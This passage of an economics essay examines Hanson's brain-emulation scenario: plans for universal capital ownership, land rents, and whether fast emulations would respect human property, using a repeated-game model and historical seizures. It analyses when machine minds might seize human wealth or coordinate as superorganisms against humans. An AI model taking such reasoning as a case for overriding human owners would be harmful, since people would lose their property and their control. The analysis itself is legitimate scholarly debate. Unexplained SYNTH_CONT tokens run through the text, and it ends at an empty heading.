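Another approach is to make everyone an owner before wages collapse. Hanson and the roboticist James Albus both spoke at a 2009 workshop. The chairman afterward summed up the economics session in Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009): "Everybody's going to need some capital." Albus had already worked out a detailed plan to provide it.

Albus (2011), in *Path to a Better World*, proposed that the US Federal Reserve issue credit to local banks, which would lend it to ordinary citizens to invest in approved funds. The profits would repay the loans and pay the citizens dividends. To stop the extra spending from raising prices, a second programme would withhold part of people's pay, more from high earners than low ones, and convert it into five-year savings bonds. Albus expected that after three or four decades every adult would be financially independent.

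*Investing in the Future* (2019), a blog review of the book, gives his figures. A citizen who invests $5,000 a year has $1.5 million after 50 years, which yields $55,000 a year. Reaching $1.5 million implies an annual return of about 6.1%. The loan also has to be repaid. At 3% interest, the debt would be about $560,000, and the citizen would keep about $940,000. That is still a good result, but most of the gain comes late. After ten years, the fund would hold about $66,000 against a debt of about $57,000.

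If emulations arrived in the tenth year, the outcome would depend on the loan's interest rate. At a fixed rate, the whole $66,000 would multiply with the economy while the debt barely grew. If the rate followed the market, interest would absorb most of the gain. The compulsory savings bonds would do badly either way, like other fixed-rate debt.

The reviewer doubted that the plan would raise growth, as Albus hoped. He argued that government money put into mutual funds on behalf of small investors would mostly displace other investors. He also thought that officials would have to control the accounts closely, since many people would otherwise spend the money. But he considered spreading ownership a far better idea than a basic income. His doubt about growth matters little for biological humans facing a wage collapse, because who owns the assets matters more to them than whether the plan speeds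 up growth.

Several later proposals have the same aim. *Implementing Universal Capital Accounts in the U.S.* also proposes buying capital on credit, for everyone with an active Social Security number, and repaying the debt from what the capital earns. Belinfanti, in *Citizen Capitalism*, proposes a national fund that would be free to every American adult and rely on donations, including from corporations. A social wealth fund, as Autonomy (2018) defines it, belongs to all citizens in common and is held in permanent trust, with the returns used for everyone's benefit. Common ownership prevents a poor family from selling its stake in a bad month, and gives children born later the same claim as everyone else. But it also allows a single bad manager or hostile government to ruin everyone at once. The two American schemes would do nothing for the poorer half of the world's population outside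 the United States.

Governments could also tax owners and pay everyone else. In Europe and North America, taxes and transfers already cut income gaps by more than 30%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary*. The *Executive Summary* also estimates that a minimum tax on billionaires and people with more than 100 million could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world output. Shared among the poorer half of the world's adults, that is only about €185 to €455 each a year. If output doubled six times and the tax kept pace, each adult would get roughly €12,000 to €29,000 a year. Governments could also give the poorer half a permanent stake fairly cheaply, since a single transfer of about 2% of the world's wealth would double what they own.

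The harder problem is that a government can tax only the people and assets within its reach. Hanson warns that a plan to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly, because the gains may arise in another region. A country with no emulation city, whose people own little, would have almost nothing to tax, so its population would depend on foreign generosity. A fund that had bought shares around the world beforehand would avoid this problem, but the countries that most need such a fund are also the least able to pay for it.

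### Ford's objection

All these schemes assume that capital gains value as wages fall. The writer and business owner Martin Ford disputed this in 2009, in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*. He argued that workers are also customers, so consumption would collapse if wages did. Firms would stop investing if hardly anyone could buy their products. Share prices depend on expected profits, which would then be minimal. Ford called it circular to expect Hanson's owners to support consumption with gains on their shares, because those gains would themselves depend on consumption. He compared this reasoning to a perpetual asset bubble.

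But wages are a cost to employers as well as an income to workers. In an economy that produces €100 of goods, €65 might go to workers and €35 to owners. If machines replace all the workers and output stays the same, the owners receive the whole €100, which is still enough to buy all the goods. The owners won't want €65 more of groceries and small cars, so firms that sell those things to workers will shrink. But the owners can buy other things, including more machines, which are very profitable at this stage.

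The objection is weaker still in the case of emulations, because they are customers themselves. Billions of them would spend their wages on processors, electricity and cooling, creating an enormous market for the firms that supply these. The economist Anton Korinek makes a similar point about machines in general in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018). Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek treats both as entities that absorb spending to maintain or multiply themselves and supply services in return. He sets out to show that an economy made up only of machines is feasible, and if he is right, growth doesn't require human consumers.

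Ford's argument is stronger for the first months of the transition. Frightened or unsure investors may hoard money, as Ford says some very rich people did in the financial crisis when they had gold delivered to their estates. Spending and share prices could then both fall even though the new technology was highly productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) interpret the Great Depression similarly. Better farming methods lowered crop prices and farm incomes, farmers couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities, and city workers lost customers. Many small shareholders would have to sell during such a slump to buy food and would miss the growth that followed.

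Firms that sell to emulations would lose little if a billion humans could no longer buy anything. This point, which also answers Ford, undermines the common hope that businesses would never let most people become destitute because they would lose their customers.

### Goods that nobody can make more of

People with capital would find some things easier to afford than others. Emulated workers would make most manufactured goods cheaper, along with services such as design, entertainment and medical advice. Land is different because its supply is fixed. Energy is limited by how quickly anyone can find sites for power stations and build them, and food needs both land and energy.

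Korinek and Stiglitz analyse machines that substitute perfectly for human workers, like those in Hanson's growth model. Adding a machine worker lowers human wages and raises the earnings of factories, land and whatever else labour works with. Apart from the machine's own contribution to output, the owners of these assets gain exactly what human workers lose.

In the long run, the result depends on whether the supply of those other inputs can grow. If labour needs only factories, investors build more of them until each worker has as much equipment as before, and in the simplest case human wages end up unchanged. If it also needs land, ever more workers have to share the same area, so growth eventually slows, real wages fall, and the gains go to landowners. Even a worker whose pay still buys the same number of shoes is worse off if richer tenants outbid her for her home.

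Korinek takes this further in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until people can barely feed themselves. Korinek imagines humans and machines as two populations that both need resources to survive and multiply. Machines become cheaper to reproduce as computing improves, while a human child needs about as much food and space as ever. At first the machines mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and humans benefit from cheaper goods. Later, as the machines multiply, their demand raises the price of land and energy until people without assets can't afford to live. The human population could shrink without mass starvation, because people may feel too poor to have children.

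Emulations fit the argument well, since they pay for their own hardware and multiply whenever a new copy can cover its costs. The Malthusian era is a historical parallel. Korinek points out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was then the most important input, while one more labourer produced roughly what he ate. Landowners could live comfortably while labourers stayed near subsistence. Biological humans would be like the landowners if they held enough land. If they held none, they would be worse off than the labourers, since nobody would need their work.

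A fixed income gives little protection against rising land rents. A retiree with a guaranteed €20,000 a year might spend €1,000 of it on food, of which €200 pays for farmland. If rents double every month and all other prices stay the same, the farmland for her food costs €12,800 a year after six months and €25,600 after seven, so she can no longer afford to eat. A public payment would have to rise with land rents to remain useful.

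Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing the income from land to compensate the losers. Such a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, so in principle it wouldn't discourage any production, and its revenue would rise automatically with rents. Their result shows that society could afford to protect people without assets, though landowners may have enough political influence to prevent it.

### How much land a shrinking share can rent

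In a production function like Hanson's, land rent is a constant fraction of output, so if output grows 4,096-fold and the amount of land stays the same, the average rent per hectare also grows 4,096-fold. Under other assumptions, rents could rise more slowly than the economy.

Suppose a woman has €200,000 and spends 3% of it a year, or €6,000, on renting one hectare. The economy doubles every month, and her investments grow 5% more slowly. After a year she has about €540 million, 3% of which is €16.2 million. Rent has risen with the economy, so the hectare now costs about €24.6 million a year and she can afford 66% of it. Her share of total wealth has also fallen to 66% of what it was, and the land she can rent shrinks in proportion to that share, however much money she has.

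She could still be extremely well off. Her €16.2 million would buy far more clothes, machines and virtual entertainment than before, and two thirds of a hectare is plenty for a house and garden. The danger is greater for someone who starts with barely enough land to live on, or who spends all of a fixed income, since the €6,000 that once rented a hectare would rent 2.4 square metres a year later.

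A family that owns its farm outright avoids rising rents, and can go on living there and growing food even if its share of the world's wealth collapses. But it would still owe any tax based on the land's market value. If a €200,000 farm rose with the economy to about €820 million, a 1% property tax would be about €8.2 million a year, and a family with no other income would have to sell some of the land.

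### Where biological humans would live

Hanson's dense cities are the main reason to think land might stay affordable for most people. According to *Reason*, he considers the likely sites to be on coasts and closer to the poles, where cooling is easier, and speculates that the first might be in Norway. The cities would be too hot for people, and the emulations would not want to use valuable space for human bodies. Residents of the chosen sites would have to leave, though homeowners would presumably receive a great deal of money. Most people live far from such places and could stay where they are.

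The cities would need little room. If each filled a circle 15 kilometres across, the limit for comfortable meetings, a thousand of them would cover about 0.1% of the Earth's land. Rents in the centres could then be enormous while rents in a Bolivian village hardly changed. Land the emulations had no use for might become very cheap to buy. A field whose rent never rose would lose most of its value when interest rates rose, as a fixed-rate bond does. At 835% interest, it would sell for about six weeks' rent. Such a field would be a poor investment, but anyone with a little capital could afford a place to live.

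Towns today cover a small part of the land and draw on farms, mines and forests that cover far more. Emulations don't eat, but they need power, metals and somewhere to release heat. Humanity now uses roughly one ten-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, doubling every month, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about fourteen months. Emulations would probably get more value from each unit of energy than today's economy does, and they might develop sources other than sunlight. But if they relied on solar power, they would soon want deserts and then farmland, and rents would rise even far from cities.

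Hanson's expectation that humans will keep most of the Earth therefore seems reasonable for the early part of the era, but less secure if the fastest growth continues until the era ends. He doesn't expect them to keep it indefinitely. According to Reason, he thinks the economies that grow out of the emulations' economy could fill the Earth within a few calendar decades, and that the natural world's long-run prospects look poor. A retiree who is forty when wages collapse could still be alive when that happens.

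## Why emulations might leave human property alone

High returns and cheap land help biological humans only if the emulations let them keep what they own. In a short passage of *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains why they might by comparing biological humans with today's retirees. Working people could kill retirees and divide up their houses and savings, but they don't. Hanson says this is because such an attack would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone relies on, and because workers have many direct social ties to retirees. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that biological humans could live among emulations in the same way. Caplan criticised this as a weak argument for human safety, and Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he could offer few guarantees.

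### The premises

The retiree argument has four premises: emulations use the same legal, financial and political systems as humans; robbing one class of owners endangers every contract; retired emulations are vulnerable in much the same way as humans; and emulations keep their social ties to humans.

The case for a shared law goes back to Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post about future "robots", meaning thinking machines of any kind. Most of his students wanted robots to be weak and low in status, while the experts at a workshop mostly wanted them to have the right values. Hanson compared the choice to emigration. Someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where she can prosper without much fear of theft, and cares little how its people answer opinion surveys. If she is retiring, she also cares less whether anyone there values her skills. Hanson thinks humans will be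 in the retiree's position once machines are vastly more capable than people. In his view, humans could live comfortably in a very strange society if its members used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with humans.

Humans and emulations would find it hard to share one legal system if the emulations ran 1,000 times faster. If courts gave defendants 30 days of the emulations' subjective time to answer a claim, a biological human would have 43 minutes and would usually lose by default. Humans would need longer deadlines, which could look like a special privilege. But many retired emulations would also be slow, so a rule that set deadlines by each party's speed would help both groups without mentioning biology.

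In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post about his answer to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson argues that our descendants would hesitate to violate a deeply entrenched practice of contract law, because one violation could lead to others and threaten everything that depends on contracts. For example, if a city cancelled all shares owned by humans, an emulations' bank about to lend money to a hardware firm would have to consider whether a later majority would cancel its loan.

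Fear of losing property would be unusually expensive in the emulations' economy because interest rates would be so low. Even if output doubled every month, interest would be only about 0.83% per subjective year. A lender who saw a 1% chance of losing everything each subjective year would want about 1.8%, which would more than double the cost of borrowing.

A retired emulation pays for its hardware from small savings, which faster minds could easily take. Any worker that expects to retire therefore has reason to oppose a law that lets faster minds take property from slower ones. If every worker retired after one subjective century and the population doubled monthly, there would be about 77 retired emulations for every 100 at work, and more if growth were slower. Retirees would have hardly any votes under speed-weighted voting, so they would depend on workers who expected to retire too. Hanson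 told MIT IDE that humans and retired emulations would both care a lot about what came after the emulation era.

One reason to accept the last premise is that the first emulations would remember human parents, spouses and friends, and would presumably not want to see them robbed. Hanson makes his argument conditional on such ties lasting, but doesn't claim that they will.

### Contracts or proven values

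The exchange with Chalmers concerned superintelligent machines in general and treated emulation as one way to create them. Chalmers listed four possible futures for humans beside such machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that the two groups have little or no contact, while inferiority means that humans share a world with the machines as lesser members. Hanson's retirees would fall between these two, since they would keep most of the Earth but depend on investments in cities they could not enter or keep track of.

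Chalmers liked neither future and preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thought this would probably mean giving up the biological brain eventually, so it would not help people who want to keep theirs. Ideally, he thought, people would prove in advance that machines not copied from a person, and any machines those went on to build, would always have benign values, but he considered it optimistic to expect this.

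Hanson considered the worry about values a distraction. His first response, *Seek Peace, Not Values* (April 2010), traced it to a fear of strangers that made sense for our distant ancestors, who could keep the peace only with people they knew. Modern societies live in peace with very different foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Each side needs to understand the other's language and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't need to share values. Hanson thinks these methods depend far more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on empathy.

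In his second response, which Chalmers answered, Hanson compared the conflict with ordinary conflicts between generations. Older people want younger ones to spare them and, often, to preserve their customs. Hanson proposed a type of contract for each wish. Under a retirement contract, people pay while they are productive and receive support later. Under a bequest contract, they leave money to younger people who agree to keep certain loyalties.

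For example, a family could put $1,000 into a fund that pays a group of emulations as long as the family's home stays undisturbed. If the fund kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4.1 million after a year, before any payments. The payments would have to come every 44 minutes to feel like a monthly salary to a fast emulation.

Hanson thinks relying on contracts is safer than seeking proof that no future mind will ever have the wrong values, because such a guarantee would require permanent control over everyone who makes minds. Societies already know how to enforce contracts, and they can extend the practice step by step. He admits that this is not certain to work, and that today's courts enforce few conditions in bequests because people dislike being ruled by the dead. The fund in the example is also human property itself, so it would protect the family's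 home only as long as the emulations respected contracts anyway.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to this and other commentaries, Chalmers raised two problems that come from the machines' much greater power. Humans may have less to offer the machines than the machines could gain by taking another path, and the machines may have little incentive to respect existing human law. He added that both problems depend on what the machines want, so values remain crucial even on Hanson's approach. He also thought that meetings between indigenous and invading peoples tended to show that similar motives might not be enough.

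The second of these problems is more serious for biological humans. They would have plenty to offer at first because they would own most of the capital, but that helps only while the emulations accept their ownership. One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* also pointed out that people who can build machines to value obeying the law can presumably give them other values too. Nobody would have to build that value into emulations, because they would start as copies of people who had mostly paid their debts and obeyed the law. Hanson's approach therefore suits emulations better than it suits machines of unknown character.

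Caplan draws the opposite conclusion from emulations' human nature. He wrote at Econlib that humans would stay in charge of robot-like machines, but that minds with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them. Both men can point to real human behaviour, since people keep promises to strangers for decades but have also robbed and killed their neighbours. A copied brain would have both tendencies, so which one prevails would depend largely on incentives.

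### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theory can help explain those incentives without assuming that emulations are kind. In a simple example, three families of copies, each descended from one scanned person, have strengths of 45, 35 and 20 in a conflict. The two stronger families could rob the weakest and share the proceeds, but then the strongest could rob the middle family. If the middle family thinks ahead, it defends the weakest, because their combined strength of 55 exceeds the strongest family's 45.

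This reasoning does not extend to biological humans. They think at a thousandth of the speed of emulations, so their strength is close to zero and nobody needs them as allies. A family has a selfish reason to defend them only if it expects an attack on humans to weaken the rule that will one day protect the family.

A simple calculation shows how strong that reason has to be. Suppose the emulations seize all human property and divide it in proportion to what each family already owns. If *s* is the human share of all wealth, each family's wealth rises by *s*/(1 − *s*) of its previous level. Let *b* be the chance that the seizure breaks the rule, so that stronger groups afterwards rob any family that becomes weak. Let *q* be the chance per subjective year that a given family becomes weak, and *d* the yearly rate at which it discounts future losses. If it would then lose everything, it does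 better to leave humans alone as long as

*s*/(1 − *s*) < *b* × *q*/(*q* + *d*)

A loss at an unknown future date counts today for *q*/(*q* + *d*) of an immediate loss, where *q* is the family's yearly chance of becoming weak and *d* is its yearly discount rate. If *q* is 1% and *d* is 3%, the discount rate Hanson uses for people, the future loss counts for a quarter of an immediate one. If *d* is 0.25%, it counts for 80%.

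| Chance that robbing humans breaks the rule for everyone | Largest human share that is safe if emulations discount by 3% | Largest human share that is safe if they discount by 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.8% |

These figures depend on their assumptions, but they suggest that emulations would have the most reason to take human property early in the era. Humans would then own nearly everything, and emulations would have little of their own to lose if property rules broke down. As human wealth fails to keep up with the economy's doublings, humans' share falls and robbing them becomes less attractive. The most dangerous period may be when emulations already run the economy but humans still own most of it.

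The calculation also leaves out the immediate damage from a seizure. If a seizure cost every family 10% of its wealth by making credit more expensive and reducing trade, the safe human share in the table's 10% row would rise from 2.4% to 11% at the higher discount rate. Humans are therefore much safer if a seizure would disrupt business at once than if emulations only fear what might happen centuries later.

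This kind of restraint requires many groups, none strong enough to ignore the rest. Another reader of *Prefer Law to Values* argued that powerful elites had rigged markets and courts for most of history, but that a fair law might survive among machines if they were plentiful and competed with one another. He added that the law would have to include effective ways to prevent any centralised power.

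Future power also has to be uncertain. If a family is almost sure to stay in power, *q* is close to zero, and so is the right-hand side of the formula. Finally, the groups must have no easy way to agree that humans are an exception. If they can all promise to take property only this once and only from humans, and they believe one another, *b* is close to zero and even a small human fortune is worth taking.

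### A line that emulations never cross

A law might protect the property of every owner except those with biological brains. Emulations would not have to fear losing that protection themselves, because none will ever become a biological human, whereas today's workers can expect to become retirees. Hanson concedes this in *The Age of Em*, where he claims only that retired emulations are vulnerable in similar ways.

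In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advises making the line between "them" and "us" less noticeable than other lines. The two groups should live intermingled, so that many alliances include members of both, and should use the same institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Living intermingled hardly fits his own scenario, in which the emulations live in cities too hot for people and think too fast for conversation with them, so that leaves the advice about shared institutions.

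The post also mentions an advantage for humans in wanting different things from emulations. If newcomers prefer mountain views, their wealth raises the price of sea views less. Emulations have no use for food or ordinary houses, so they have less reason to take them. But the same difference also divides humans from emulations more sharply.

A better reply is that sharp lines would also divide the emulations from one another. Most would be copies of a few hundred people, and a copy of one person could never become a copy of another. If it were safe to rob any group that the robbers could never join, each family of copies would have to fear all the others. To rob only humans, the emulations would need a reason that applied to none of their own families. They could say that humans do no work and can't fight back, but that also describes retired emulations. An exception based on biology alone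 would threaten no emulation directly, but every other minority would learn from it that the majority makes exceptions.

The reply weakens the objection without removing it. Bankers and judges might all understand that the exception applies only to biological humans, and go on trusting one another's contracts. Human societies have often kept their promises to insiders while robbing outsiders. In the game, a clear line between biological humans and emulations makes *b* much smaller than it is for pensioners today, but nobody knows how much smaller.

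### When a few families can agree

The families might also find it easy to act together. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a seminar on the same argument, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared them to social insects and to the cells of a body. Such groups would be very well coordinated internally, and Shulman thinks this could increase the risk that they override human values.

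Five superorganisms would have only ten pairs that might distrust each other, compared with 44,850 pairs among 300 independent families, which supports his concern. The superorganisms would also have time to work out an agreement, since they would experience 19 years in each calendar week.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies who share values may be less tempted to steal from one another, but they still need property rights against the copies of other people, who might rob or even enslave them. Once such a system exists, extending it to dealings among copies of the same person takes little effort compared with making them all share the same values. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that emulations' organisations would be somewhat larger than ours.

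This is a good reason to expect property law to survive among the emulations, but a weaker reason to expect it to cover humans, because five superorganisms could sign a treaty that protected only themselves. They might also support their retired copies from family funds, or have copies that were content to end when their work was done. Working emulations would then not need general retirement contracts, and the interest they are supposed to share with humans would disappear.

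Shulman adds that the same internal coordination could help solve global coordination problems. Superorganisms that wanted to protect humans could therefore make and keep a promise to do so better than competing firms could. But humans would then depend on the superorganisms' goodwill, a dependence Hanson hoped to avoid by preferring law to values.

### Ties over subjective centuries

Caplan thinks emulations would develop "a radically separate identity and social network" within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. He regards these as the preconditions for violent and possibly genocidal conflict, and adds that even a small risk in each generation of emulations would add up quickly in human time.

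Personal ties between emulations and biological humans would be few and weak from the start. If 300 people were scanned and each had 150 relatives and friends, at most 45,000 biological humans, or about one in 180,000, would have known any of them. A mother whose scanned son had become a million workers could keep in touch with only a few of them. If one of them wrote to her and she took a day to answer, the wait would feel like almost three years to him.

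However, emulations' generations differ from ours. An employer who needs a young worker in the era's tenth subjective century has to copy a mind stored earlier in its life, unless somebody has raised new emulations from childhood. The copy would remember a human childhood and human friends as clearly as the first emulations did. Retired emulations that ran at about human speed could also stay in ordinary contact with people they had known.

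Caplan is therefore too confident about how fast the memories would fade, but memories of a few humans would do little to protect all eight billion. An emulation might make sure that its own sister kept her house and still vote for taxes that forced other humans out of theirs. Today's pension systems don't depend on such affection either, since most workers help to support retirees they will never meet.

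### The premises that carry the weight

The argument could hold without the social ties, and perhaps without the likeness between humans and retired emulations, but it needs both the common institutions and the fear of precedent, which depend on each other. If human wealth sat in separate funds under a separate human court, emulations could cancel all of it without affecting their own contracts. If humans owned the same kinds of shares as everyone else, under the same general rules, a seizure would be more likely to frighten other owners. Many people would probably demand special protections for humans, but these could make human property easier to seize.

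Even a law that treats everyone alike can ruin one group. Hanson noted this danger in 2009, writing that natives of a democracy might fear that a large number of immigrants would vote to overturn the law that had let the natives prosper. In the comments on *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagined 100 trillion machine minds voting to remove oxygen from the air because it causes fires and corrodes metal. Ten billion humans would be too few to outvote them. The reader also suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out all the old wealth.

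Retired emulations would help to oppose the inflation, because it would destroy their savings too. But they would have no reason to oppose the removal of oxygen, and might welcome it because their hardware would last longer. The retiree argument therefore applies to what humans and retired emulations have in common, such as savings, shares and contracts, but much less to farmland, clean water, a mild climate or breathable air. In the reader's example, the machines keep the first retirees comfortable by subsidising oxygen for everyone already alive who needs it, but charge newcomers, including the retirees' children, the market price.

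## How property has fared when its owners lost power

Many groups have owned property that they could no longer defend, and what happened to it is a fair test of the retiree argument, although none of them lived a thousand times more slowly than their neighbours. If the argument is sound, owners should be safer where they share courts and markets with the people who could rob them. Anyone who robs them anyway should suffer financially, because lenders and investors will be scared off.

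### Tasmania, where the two sides shared no law

Britain founded a penal colony in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. Between 3,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal people lived on the island. Clashes were sporadic for twenty years, then became frequent once free settlers came for the grassland. The government granted 441,871 acres in 1823 alone (Calder 2008, *Routing a Rebellion or Crushing a Crime Wave?*). The best sheep pasture was also the main hunting ground of the Mairremmener, a people of about 1,000, and the new farms cut their routes between the coast and the highlands.

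The colony's law could punish Aboriginal people but did little to protect them. An 1805 order promised to protect them and their property, but the government treated the land as belonging to nobody. Courts hanged Aboriginal men for murder, although Aboriginal people could not testify because witnesses had to swear a Christian oath. In April 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur ordered the Mairremmener out of the settled districts and offered their leaders passports for their yearly journey between the coast and the highlands. Almost nobody could explain this to them. At a public meeting in 1830, one speaker doubted that five people on the island could hold a conversation with them. Arthur declared martial law in November 1828, which Calder calls in effect a licence to kill.

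The British had far more men and guns, but the war was hard on a small colony. Clements (2013) puts colonial casualties between 1824 and 1831 at 450 or more. In 1830 Arthur sent 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a long line. The operation cost about £35,000, and they captured one man and a boy. Clashes did fall from 222 that year to 66 the next. By then the war had probably killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people. The last eastern bands surrendered at the end of 1831, and the government moved nearly all the survivors to Flinders Island, where disease and a low birth rate reduced about 220 people to 46 by 1847. Aboriginal Tasmanian communities still exist, largely descended from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

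The settlers gained a great deal for what they spent. The £35,000 was less than two shillings for each acre granted in 1823 alone, and much of the money went to the colony's own merchants, millers and farmers. Arthur later became a baronet. No settler had reason to fear that another line of soldiers would come for his farm, so the seizure did not weaken property among the British.

Staying out of the war did not protect eight tribes in the north-west either. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, the Van Diemen's Land Company received 250,000 acres where they lived, and its manager encouraged his employees to kill them.

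Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that conquerors rarely gain by taking everything, and calls Tasmania the most plausible exception he knows. He explains it by the enormous gap in technology and the lack of authorities to negotiate with. The second explanation is doubtful, since Aboriginal envoys negotiated the surrender of 1831. Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur wrote in 1832 that it had been "a fatal error" to settle the island without a treaty, and that the inhabitants understood treaties well. Reynolds (2011), in *An Indelible Stain?*, thinks Arthur's statement may have been real regret, a clever appeal to humanitarian superiors in London, or both.

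### Owners who had treaties

New Zealand had the kind of treaty Arthur regretted not having, but Māori still lost most of their land in the North Island. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs signed in 1840, guaranteed them their land. In 1860 Māori still owned about four fifths of the North Island, but by 1910 they owned roughly a quarter. The government confiscated some of the land after the wars of the 1860s. Māori lost much of the rest through a special court that turned common ownership into individual titles, which settlers could buy one at a time. Court fees and survey costs pushed many owners into debt and then into selling. The shared legal system slowed the loss of Māori land, but it also gave buyers a way to acquire it.

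The Cherokees in Georgia had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and in 1838 the army drove the Cherokees west. About 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Assadi considers the removal a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and made later wars costlier. It did have that effect on other tribes, but it gave white Americans no new reason to doubt the deeds to their own farms, and the retiree argument depends on that kind of doubt.

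Conquerors have also left a good deal of property alone. Assadi notes that some Indian princely families kept their lands throughout British rule. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he adds that Aztec royalty joined the Spanish nobility, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn northern China into pasture when an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. In each case the conquered were useful, because princes and nobles helped to govern and farmers paid taxes out of what they grew. Biological humans would have no labour to tax and no province to run, so these examples give them little reason to expect the same treatment.

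### The English monasteries

English monks and nuns in the 1530s met nearly every condition for safety in Hanson's argument. They had held their land for centuries under the same common law as their neighbours, and they leased, lent and borrowed in the same markets. They owned perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the country's land. But Henry VIII controlled armed force, and they did not. In 1536 he had Parliament dissolve the smaller religious houses, then he pressed the larger ones to surrender. By 1540 all of the roughly 800 were gone.

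Henry VIII used the law to take the monasteries' property. A new Court of Augmentations took over the estates, generally honoured the tenants' leases and the monasteries' debts, and paid most of the monks a modest pension for life. The Crown sold much of the land to gentry and merchants, who then had good reason to defend the change. When Mary I brought England back to the Catholic Church in the 1550s, she and the Pope had to let the buyers keep the land.

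The seizure provoked a large rebellion in the north, which the king put down, and it closed many schools and hospitals. It did not ruin farming or credit. Tenants kept ploughing the same fields and paid their rent to a new landlord. The next king's government followed the precedent by dissolving the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, but did not extend it to ordinary landowners, many of whom had profited from the first seizure.

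In the repeated game described earlier, the safety of the weakest owners depends on *b*, the chance that robbing them breaks the rule for everyone. The monasteries are the hardest historical case for Hanson to explain away, because *b* seems to have been small for them even though they shared a legal system with the people who robbed them.

### Russia and China

Assadi's main evidence that seizing property harms those who seize it comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and banned private trade. In the AXRP interview he says, without citing a source, that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. The world war, the civil war and the printing of money caused part of this damage. Even so, the government abandoned the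 policy in 1921 and let peasants sell their surplus grain again.

The collapse is weaker evidence about retirees than it first appears, because the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they needed. A peasant who expects to lose his surplus sows less, whereas a retired shareholder who loses her dividends has no work to withhold. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this objection, arguing that the usual reasons for respecting property apply to owners who do something useful, and that a society could stop respecting the property of the rest. Assadi replied, much as Hanson does, that everyone who may one day be useless would fear the same treatment.

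The events of 1921 count against that reply. The government restored enough private property to get peasants and traders working, but it gave nothing back to the old landlords and shareholders. So the damage from a seizure can force a government to respect property again without helping the people whose property it took.

Foreign holders of the tsar's bonds resemble Hanson's retirees more closely than Russian peasants do. The bondholders produced nothing that Russia needed, and many were French savers who lived partly on the interest. The Soviet government cancelled the debt in 1918. It had poor access to foreign loans for decades afterwards, but the government lasted until 1991. In the 1990s Russia paid the French holders a small fraction of what they had lost.

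China is a useful check because the seizures there came in stages. After the Communists won in 1949, the new government took more than 40% of the country's farmland from landlords and richer peasants and gave it to poorer peasants. By many estimates, the campaign killed a million or more landlords. Grain output rose in those years because peace had returned and most of the new owners already worked the land. In 1956 the owners of city businesses gave up their firms in exchange for yearly interest payments of 5% of the assessed value, but the state stopped the payments a decade later. The great famine began only in 1959, after the state had taken the peasants' own farms and put them into communes. The earlier seizures from landlords and business owners had caused no comparable fall in output.

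### Property that lasted

In 1648 a Dutch water board borrowed 1,000 guilders at 5% to repair a dike and promised to pay interest forever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003 and has since collected interest from the board's successor. The promise has held through a French annexation and two world wars, although lenders long ago accepted a cut in the rate to 2.5%. Neither the bond's owners nor the water board had an army, but they used the same courts, and the board needed lenders to trust it because it would always have dikes to repair.

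The bond is famous for still paying interest, but the payments have lost nearly all their value. The original 50 guilders a year was about two months' pay for a labourer, while the present payment of €11.35 is less than an hour's pay at the Dutch minimum wage. The owner lost the difference because the payment did not rise with prices, not because anyone seized it.

The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge did better than the monasteries, although they owned land and served religion in much the same way. Several are more than 700 years old. An act of 1545 gave Henry VIII the power to dissolve them too, but he left them alone and founded new ones, partly with monastic wealth. The colleges trained the clergy, lawyers and officials that the Crown relied on, and their former members sat in Parliament and at court. The French revolutionary government closed similar medieval colleges in Paris in 1793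 and took their property.

Today's pensioners are the case closest to Hanson's own comparison. People of working age control the army and the police, and pensioners mostly do no paid work. Hanson writes that rich countries still usually keep their promises to pensioners, though crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce what they receive. Governments have also taken pension savings directly. Argentina nationalised its private pension funds in 2008, Hungary took over most of its own in 2010, and Poland took about half in 2014. All three promised state pensions in exchange, and none suffered an economic collapse as a result.

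Pensioners have two protections that biological humans would lack. They vote in large numbers, with votes that count as much as anyone else's, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner. The safety of their property is good evidence that people respect the property of those who no longer work, but it doesn't show how much people would respect it if pensioners couldn't vote.

### The British landed class

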